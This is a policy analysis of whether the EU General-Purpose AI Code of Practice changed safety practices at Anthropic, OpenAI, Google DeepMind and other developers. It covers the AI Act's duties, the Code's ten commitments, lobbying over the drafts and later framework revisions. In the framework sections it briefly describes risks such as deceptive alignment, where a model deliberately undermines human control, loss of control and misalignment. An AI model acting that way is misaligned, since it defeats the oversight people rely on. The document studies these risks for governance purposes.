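# Whether the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Changed Frontier Developers' Safety Practices

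## The Code, the law behind it and the promises developers had already made

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind of model that can write, translate, program and answer questions, and that other firms build into their own products. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code and follows it can point to that fact to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months, and more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*. (Prović works at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, so the brief is well informed but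 hardly detached.)

One chapter of the Code deals with severe risks from the most capable models. When the Code appeared, the largest developers had been publishing their own policies on those risks for up to two years. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, were already testing new models for their usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, so it is far from clear that the Code has any bearing on the tests they run today. Any claim that the Code changed something has to start from what the law requires and what the companies had promised before the law applied.

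### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market, which the Act calls a provider. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 otherwise has little to do with severe risk.

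The safety duties are in Article 55, and they fall only on providers of models with systemic risk. In the Act this means a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to things like public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, keeps a copy of the law online, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four duties. The provider must:

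- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the hardware it sits on.

Article 55 gives little more detail than that. It contains no list of risks, no pass mark for evaluations and no definition of "adequate". Prović describes the breadth as deliberate, since detailed rules for such a fast-moving technology would be out of date before they applied. The European standards bodies would normally fill in the detail, but that can take years, and the Code is meant to cover the gap.

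The main test for whether a model carries systemic risk is how much computation went into training it. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used a total of more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above this threshold can contest the presumption by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

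The threshold may cover more than the Code's drafters planned for. They expected the safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at any one time, whereas Prović counted about 33 models over the threshold in July 2025 and called the discrepancy notable. It is probably smaller than it looks, because the drafters were counting companies and Prović was counting models, and the big developers each have several. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law.

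### The three dates

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is one of these models.

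According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to test it, order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, the 3 percent limit applies. The Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are structured conversations with a provider, but it has also begun sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of these to 24 August 2026.

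In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (such as those used in hiring or in medical devices) to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Under this timetable, the developers had a binding legal duty from August 2025, but nobody could punish them for ignoring it until August 2026. A company that changed its practice in that year may have been preparing for enforcement, or it may have been doing what it would have done anyway. If a company changed nothing in that year, that is weak evidence that the Code does nothing, because enforcement had not begun.

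### What a signature is worth in law

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of practice and set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for having them ready. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself and impose them through an implementing act, a binding measure that does not need a new law. Holistic AI's *Article 56* gives the current wording. Because of this fallback, developers involved in the drafting knew that without a code they could accept, they might face rules they had less say in. The Code was ready ten weeks after the first deadline, three weeks before the Commission could have stepped in.

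The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", although commentators often say it does.

A presumption of conformity is a familiar device in EU product law. If a manufacturer follows the relevant harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has formally requested, the authorities start from the position that the product complies, and it is for them to show otherwise. The AI Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and, under Article 41, to "common specifications", which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are lacking. It does not attach it to codes of practice. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) have the same structure:

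- a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published;
- a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets the presumption, as far as the standard covers the duty in question;
- a provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirmed that these codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recital 41 of the regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, gives this as the reason for deleting the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. (The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page still prints the old paragraph directly after the new one, which may explain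 some of the confusion about the codes' legal effect.) The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, already included the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Signing the Code mostly gives a company an easier time with the regulator. When it invited signatures, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it offered them more predictability and less paperwork. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties the chapter covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that does not sign at all has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 but has to build its own case that it meets them. Prović expected that such a case might attract closer scrutiny, and that most providers would use the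 Code for that reason.

In principle, a signatory could follow the Code to the letter and still breach the Act, while a company that refused to sign could comply with it. The fines are for breaches of the Act. This matters for whether the Code caused developers to change their practices, because a true presumption of conformity would give them a strong legal reason to match the Code line by line. Their actual reason is weaker, since matching the Code is just the easiest way to keep the AI Office satisfied.

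### What the Code contains

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter does the same sort of work for the copyright policy. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter ("the safety chapter") is only for providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. It consists of ten commitments, each with more specific measures beneath it:

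1. Framework: write a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework (a "Code framework") for managing systemic risk, follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office.
2. Risk identification: find the model's systemic risks through a structured process and write scenarios for each.
3. Risk analysis: study each risk with evaluations of the model, risk modelling, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release.
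4. Risk acceptance: set criteria for what level of risk is acceptable, and decide by those criteria whether to go ahead.
5. Safety mitigations: put safeguards in place throughout the model's life so that the risks stay acceptable.
6. Security mitigations: protect the model and its hardware against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Model Reports: before release, give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and on how the company assessed and reduced them, then keep it current.
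8. Responsibility: decide who in the company answers for systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Serious incidents: track them, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
10. Documentation: keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports "as necessary".

Under Commitments 2 to 6, the company identifies a risk, measures it and compares the result with a limit it has set for itself. If the result is over the limit, the company adds protections and measures again. Frontier developers' own safety policies already described a similar process in 2025. Commitments 7 and 9 differ because they require the company to send information to a public authority that can act on it.

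### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026. They include the large-model developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow and WRITER. The rest are mostly smaller companies: AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show that it complies on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

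The length of the list is a little misleading, because the safety chapter does not yet apply to signatories with no model that is above the threshold or has been designated by the Commission. The evidence about safety practice therefore comes from a handful of companies, most of which already had a safety policy.

### What developers had promised by July 2025

The broadest promise dates from May 2024, when sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those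 thresholds. As written, these promises cover most of commitments 1 and 4 of the Code, which came fourteen months later.

Three company frameworks are the main reference points for what developers had promised before the Code. The descriptions below cover the versions in force in July 2025. Newer versions have since replaced some of them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been in effect since May 2025. It uses AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Higher levels have stricter rules for deployment (what users can get the model to do) and security (how hard the model is to steal). A model has to move up a level when it reaches certain capability thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to fully automate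 the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was at version 2, from April 2025. It tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have sufficient safeguards during development.

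Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The second version also had a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. For each level, Google DeepMind recommended a degree of security against theft, and it required a reasoned case that the risk was acceptable before a model above that level could go into general use.

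All three use the same logic, though their terms differ. The developer picks a way a catastrophe could happen and sets its threshold at the capability a model would need to make that much easier. It tests its models against the threshold as they improve, and decides in advance which safeguards a model must have once it crosses. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. The scheme is attractive because nobody needs to agree on when dangerous capabilities will arrive, or whether they ever will. A company that thinks they are decades off can sign up while giving up little.

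Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. It added extra filters against weapons-related requests and tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This was seven weeks before the Code was published and more than a year before anyone could enforce the Act.

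OpenAI's post announcing that it meant to sign, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presented the Code as reinforcing measures the company had pioneered. It named the Preparedness Framework, the system cards OpenAI publishes with major releases (documents on a model's tests, limits and safeguards), a public hub of safety test results and a network of outside experts who probe its models. OpenAI had an incentive to describe a new regulation as something it was already doing, so the post doesn't prove that it was. But OpenAI also credited that earlier work with "informing the development of a workable Code of Practice", and this claim is better supported. Prović, writing from the regulator's side, likewise saw the Code as building on an existing consensus and adding legal weight to it. If the drafters modelled the Code on the companies' practices, then a close match between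 the Code and what a company does now is very weak evidence of which caused the other.

Prović did see the Code as more prescriptive than the company policies about which risks to test for, when to test and how to document the results. The brief gives thresholds fixed in advance as an example of what the Code adds, but this is a poor example because such thresholds were already the core of all three frameworks. Its stronger point is that enforcement of the voluntary commitments depended on public pressure and the companies' willingness to keep them.

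These promises also left the companies a lot of discretion. Each company wrote its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could change the text at any time. Anthropic's policy had gone from version 1.0 to version 2.2 in twenty months. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its measures might depend on whether others in the industry adopted similar ones. Such terms are understandable when a company's competitors have promised nothing binding. Still, if Anthropic had decided in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 without the extra protections, no AI regulator could have held it to its policy.

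## What the two sides claim and what would count as a change

Soon after the Code appeared, people who knew the companies' frameworks well disagreed about how much it added to them. Some held that it required far more than the industry was doing. Others, including OpenAI, held that it mostly formalized what the leading companies already did. A middle position is that the content is familiar and the change is that a regulator can now hold companies to it.

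All of these claims can be partly true, because "practice" can mean anything from a sentence in a policy to a delayed release, and "industry" includes both Anthropic and companies with no safety policy.

### The view that the Code goes well beyond industry practice

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put this view most strongly, writing in July 2025 that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited reviews of the companies' risk management, which had found that almost none of them defined how much risk was acceptable, leaving them free to decide once they were already considering a release. It also cited a review which had found that fewer than half of the firms it covered reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber terrorism, and that the reported tests seemed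 to lack validity.

CSET's first reason is compatible with the fact that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds. Those thresholds determine only when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they leave open how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. CSET is right about that gap, but the Code only partly closes it. Each company still chooses its own risk tiers and defines them by what the model can do, much as the company frameworks did. CSET's second reason is about the typical firm, so it is good evidence that the laggards had a lot to change but little evidence about the leaders.

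Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, made a more detailed case in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary that came out two days after the Code. Papadatos listed several things that companies would have to do for the first time, or do much more thoroughly:

- Assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. No company framework dealt with all four comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation and was thin on cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control.
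- Model each risk, which means writing down the steps by which a model could lead to harm and using them to choose tests and safeguards.
- Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Companies typically stopped at comparing test results with a capability threshold.
- Bring in external evaluators as well as testing in-house.
- Name the kinds of attacker that the company's security is supposed to stop.
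- Report serious incidents to the authorities within fixed deadlines.

This list is more useful than CSET's general verdict because readers can check each item against later documents. Like Prović, Papadatos counted limits fixed in advance as new, although the leading companies already had them.

The two commentaries disagree about public disclosure. AI Frontiers treated the publication of summarised frameworks and Model Reports as a significant improvement. CSET thought the chapter offered too little transparency, since companies need to publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET's reading is closer to the final text.

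Going beyond current practice is also a low standard if current practice is poor. Papadatos conceded that the Code does not cover models a company uses only internally, that companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and that a firm already spending far more than it earns might treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

### The view that it mostly writes existing practice down

OpenAI took this view when it announced that it meant to sign. A year later, it repeated in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had "for years" tested its models extensively before release, published system cards and brought in outside experts. By OpenAI's account in the same post, these practices came before its Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators that explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements such as the Code.

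Prović, a different interested party, gives this view some support. The brief describes the Code framework as mirroring policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and says the Code differs from earlier international commitments "not in the what, but in the how", meaning templates, timelines and formal structures.

While the code was still being drafted, the industry had described it very differently. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the draft's rules on access for external evaluators. It said these would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies gave selected assessors access on strict terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, called even the final version "overly prescriptive", as reported in IAPP's *European Commission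 receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Google signed, but warned that steps that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could harm European AI.

The industry complained of heavy new burdens before the signing, and OpenAI stressed continuity afterwards. A company lobbying against a rule has reason to exaggerate the burden, and a company that has just signed has reason to suggest that it was already behaving well. The specific complaints are more informative than the general ones because they show where companies expected the Code to constrain them. Interface, the think tank that published Prović's brief, called mandatory third-party assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. It would be odd for companies to fight that hard over something they already did in full, although a company may well object to being forced to do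 what it does by choice.

### The view that enforcement is the change

Prović's brief also belongs in this camp. It predicts that the Code will give the AI Office its first view of how the developers of the most advanced models manage risk. Over time, the frameworks, Model Reports and incident logs could show which risk assessments turn out to be right, a kind of record that no voluntary commitment had produced.

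Whether this happens depends on the regulator, and the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter openly worried about that. Their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

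Enforcement could also come from American courts. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) predicted that American judges would come to treat the Code as a standard of reasonable care, making it easier to sue a company that ignored it for negligence after an accident. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit. They cite no case in which this has happened, but if they are right, the Code would put pressure on companies that never signed it.

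This view is the hardest of the three to test. Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI keeps its own safeguards because the AI Office would object if it dropped them. The Code would then have had a large effect, but a comparison of OpenAI's practice before and after the Code would show no change. This case is plausible because OpenAI's framework explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements after such a release.

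### How much of the Code had a precedent

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on what was already familiar in the Code. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative put the study online on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out. For each measure in the safety section of the Code's third draft, Stelling, Yang and colleagues collected relevant passages from companies' public documents, including frameworks and system cards. They reviewed more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

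For most of the measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. This is evidence against the view that the Code was unfamiliar to the industry, but for three reasons it does not show that the industry was already following the Code.

First, a measure could have precedents at five companies and still be new to most of the more than a dozen firms in the sample. The finding is also consistent with a good number of measures having fewer than five precedents.

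Second, a passage in a company's policy can be relevant to a measure in the Code but commit the company to much less than the measure requires. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight companies' policies with parts of the Code, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to engaging independent third parties to evaluate its models "when warranted". This wording lets OpenAI decide when the tests are needed, whereas the Code requires external evaluation unless a specific exception applies.

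Third, the documents record what companies wrote, and some companies may have done less or more than that. Stelling and colleagues warn that their report does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no position on whether the Code or the companies' policies are good. They set out to show regulators and companies where precedents existed.

The study is therefore compatible with Papadatos's list, because most measures can have some precedent somewhere while no single company does everything the Code requires. Papadatos thanked two of the study's authors, Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos, for feedback on the commentary.

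### From sixteen commitments to ten

The study used a text that then changed. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March of that year, had sixteen safety commitments, and the final version has ten. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the reduction as "consolidation rather than removal", with much of the technical detail moving to annexes. A comparison of the two texts bears this out:

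| Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| II.1 Framework; II.2 Assessment over the model's whole life; II.9 Adequacy assessments | Commitment 1 | Three became one |
| II.3 Risk identification | Commitment 2 | Stayed |
| II.4 Risk analysis; II.11 Independent external assessors | Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 | External evaluation moved to an appendix |
| II.5 Risk acceptance | Commitment 4 | Stayed |
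| II.6 Safety mitigations | Commitment 5 | Stayed |
| II.7 Security mitigations | Commitment 6 | Stayed, without a minimum level of security |
| II.8 Model Reports | Commitment 7 | Stayed |
| II.10 Responsibility; II.13 Non-retaliation | Commitment 8 | Non-retaliation became part of "healthy risk culture" |
| II.12 Serious incidents | Commitment 9 | Stayed |
| II.14 Notifications | Parts of Commitments 1 and 7 | Split up |
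| II.15 Documentation; II.16 Public transparency | Commitment 10 | Two became one, with a narrower duty to publish |

Three of the changes weakened the text. The third draft required security of at least "SL3", a level that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024 for protecting a model against well-resourced non-state attackers. In the final version, as Freshfields explains, each company defines and justifies its own security goal, and SL3 is only an optional reference point. Companies also no longer have to publish summaries for "similarly safe or safer" models, those that pose no greater risk than a model the company has already assessed. And the promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the AI Office is no longer a separate commitment. The drafters seem to have been unhappy with whistleblower protection, because they asked the AI Office, in their statement on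 the final text, to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

Other changes made the text stricter. Companies must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, whereas the draft set the period at twelve months after the model's retirement. They must keep records of serious incidents for five years, up from three in the draft.

Nearly everything in the draft survived in some form, so the main finding of Stelling and colleagues probably holds for the final Code too. On security and publication, the final text is easier to match to companies' existing practices than the draft was, so the study may understate how much of the final Code had a precedent.

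### Did the developers shape the rules?

Campaigners attributed the resemblance between the Code and company practice to the companies' privileged access to the drafting process. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, published findings from insider interviews and lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the working group chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers, and fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invited firms. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could vote for other people's questions, but could not unmute themselves.

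In the investigation's best example, Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks that companies must assess to the optional ones, and the third draft moved it.

Similar complaints continued until the end. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. In a letter quoted by IAPP, members of the European Parliament protested that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had no say on significant changes.

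The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier insisted that everyone had an equal chance to contribute and used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This seems unlikely to be literally true, since the third draft lists provider workshops as a feature of the process.

The drafters offer a better defence. They point out that the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests, and that they took in 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Their statement on the final text acknowledges "difficult trade-offs" but calls the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group on technical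 risk mitigation, called the process "exemplary" in response to criticism from the US government, not the campaigners. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers.

Access is not the same as influence, and one way to tell them apart is to compare what the industry asked for with what it got. The providers clearly felt that someone was listening. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* thanked the chairs for considering the concerns they had raised about the first draft. The later requests in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper from the German lobby register, had mixed success:

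- It asked the drafters to simplify the text and merge overlapping commitments. They did.
- It asked them to make external assessment voluntary. They refused. The edition of the final text by one of the vice-chairs, Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, shows that companies must use external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.
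- It asked them to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every company must assess. It is still there.
- It asked them to remove qualifications, such as a PhD, for the staff who evaluate models. These remain, but only as "indicative" examples with alternatives.

On security, the final text moved toward the industry's position. The earlier paper on the second draft had called for less prescriptive rules, and the final text dropped the SL3 minimum. None of this proves that lobbying caused any particular edit, because the drafters had said in March that they wanted a simpler text. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that follows AI policy, found similarly mixed changes in the third draft. The safeguards were "considerably diluted" since the first draft, it found, but companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from external assessment than under the second.

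Where the Code follows what companies were already doing, their compliance is little evidence that it had an effect. The rules on external evaluation and manipulation are better places to look, because the industry asked for weaker rules on both and did not get them. A company that has since started doing more in these areas probably would not have done so without the Code.

### Four kinds of change

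Much of the disagreement about the Code comes from people using "change" for different things. There are at least four:

- A developer changes its written policy, for example by adding manipulation to the risks it tests for.
- The regulator learns something it would not otherwise have known, because a developer sends the AI Office its framework, a Model Report or an incident report.
- The public learns something new from a system card or a published summary.
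- The developer changes its conduct: it runs a test it would have skipped, gives an external evaluator more time, tightens its security or delays a release.

These changes need not occur together. A company can write a new framework that describes exactly what it was already doing. It can also run an extra test and tell only the AI Office about it, so that outsiders see no change.

Written policy is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two dated versions, but adding a paragraph takes a company little effort. The Code most clearly adds something through reports to the regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the policies in force in July 2025, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection, and OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body. A routine report to a public authority on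 each new model goes well beyond either policy. But these reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can know that the duty exists but not how well companies fulfil it.

Public disclosure is easy to observe, but the final Code requires so little of it that a company that began publishing much more after July 2025 probably had other reasons as well. Conduct matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish. A company's own account of its conduct is some evidence, particularly if it gives dates and names the evaluators, and it is stronger evidence if those evaluators confirm it.

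The answer also depends on the company. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, but The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art. If the term in effect means whatever the best developers do, the Code will require much less change from them than from other developers.

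Auditing is an example. The Code requires each company to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic's policy already required audits of its security programme at the third safety level, and OpenAI's required regular independent security audits for models that reach its "High" threshold. xAI signed the safety chapter, but its August 2025 framework mentions no audit function. A search for precedents would find two here, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to extend their security audits to the rest of their risk management, and xAI would have to create an audit function.

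## How developers' written safety frameworks changed after signing

Between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all extended their written safety frameworks to cover harmful manipulation of people. None had a threshold for that risk when the Code came out. Google DeepMind added one to its existing policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each covered the risk in a second document, written with regulators in mind, and left their older policies in place without a manipulation threshold.

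The Code is the most likely reason for this change. It is less clear whether the new text affects the people who test and release models, because at two of the three companies it is not part of the policy that guides their safety work.

### What a Code framework has to contain

The details of Commitment 1 are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Besides a general description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, Measure 1.1 requires a Code framework to include:

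- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick extra evaluations, and why it chose them;
- the criteria, including risk tiers, by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards a model will need at each tier;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and how;
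- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the company updates the document.

Most of what the Code requires in a safety framework is similar to what company frameworks contained in 2025. The exception is a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, which those frameworks did not need. Signatories must give the AI Office an estimate with its assumptions and uncertainties, but it can be a range of dates and can draw on forecasts made with other developers.

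Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the AI Act's threshold. They must approve their framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. They then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and the same deadline applies to every update. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

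The company must reassess the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk. It must check whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next twelve months, and whether it has followed the framework. If it has broken its own rules, it must list the instances and the reasons, and make a plan to address the problem if it might happen again.

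Anthropic had already published a self-audit in October 2024, listing four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The Code requires developers to do this sort of self-audit regularly, but does not oblige them to publish the results.

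METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template that companies can adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages derive from the Code and offers sample risk tiers, noting that the Code prescribes none of them. METR also states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. This disclaimer points to a weakness in Commitment 1, because a company can fill in every heading with undemanding content. Such a framework would arguably breach the Code, whose glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but the AI Office would have to make that judgement and defend it.

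### The four risks that every signatory must cover

Under Commitment 2, a company draws up its own list of systemic risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then narrows these to risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. A company that wanted a short list could probably justify one.

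It cannot do that with the four risks in Appendix 1.4, which every signatory has to include:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
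- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

For every risk on its list, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and define measurable risk tiers. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the Code lets the company use another criterion, except for these four risks.

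### The frameworks in November 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company safety frameworks with the Code in several tables, including *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The tables summarise the relevant measures of the Code alongside what each company's public framework contains on the same subject. They cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Institute found no public framework from the last three, which are all Chinese.

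The Institute used Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025, both older than the Code. Of the three leading signatories, only Google DeepMind had a framework from after July 2025, version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September. The tables therefore give a baseline for Anthropic and OpenAI, and show Google DeepMind's framework shortly after the Code.

The baseline frameworks covered the four risks unevenly. In its table on identifying risks, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic still had cyber operations under evaluation. Anthropic had also considered including highly persuasive models but concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood." OpenAI had put nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy in a "research" group for further work, outside its three tracked categories.

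Google DeepMind's version 3.0 covered more risks, with misuse thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, separate thresholds for automated AI research, and an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. All four of the Code's risks now appeared in the framework in some form. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to "early research", and the Institute found no formal method behind it. Commitment 2 requires a structured process, so either Google DeepMind had one and did not describe it publicly, or this part of the framework did not yet meet the commitment.

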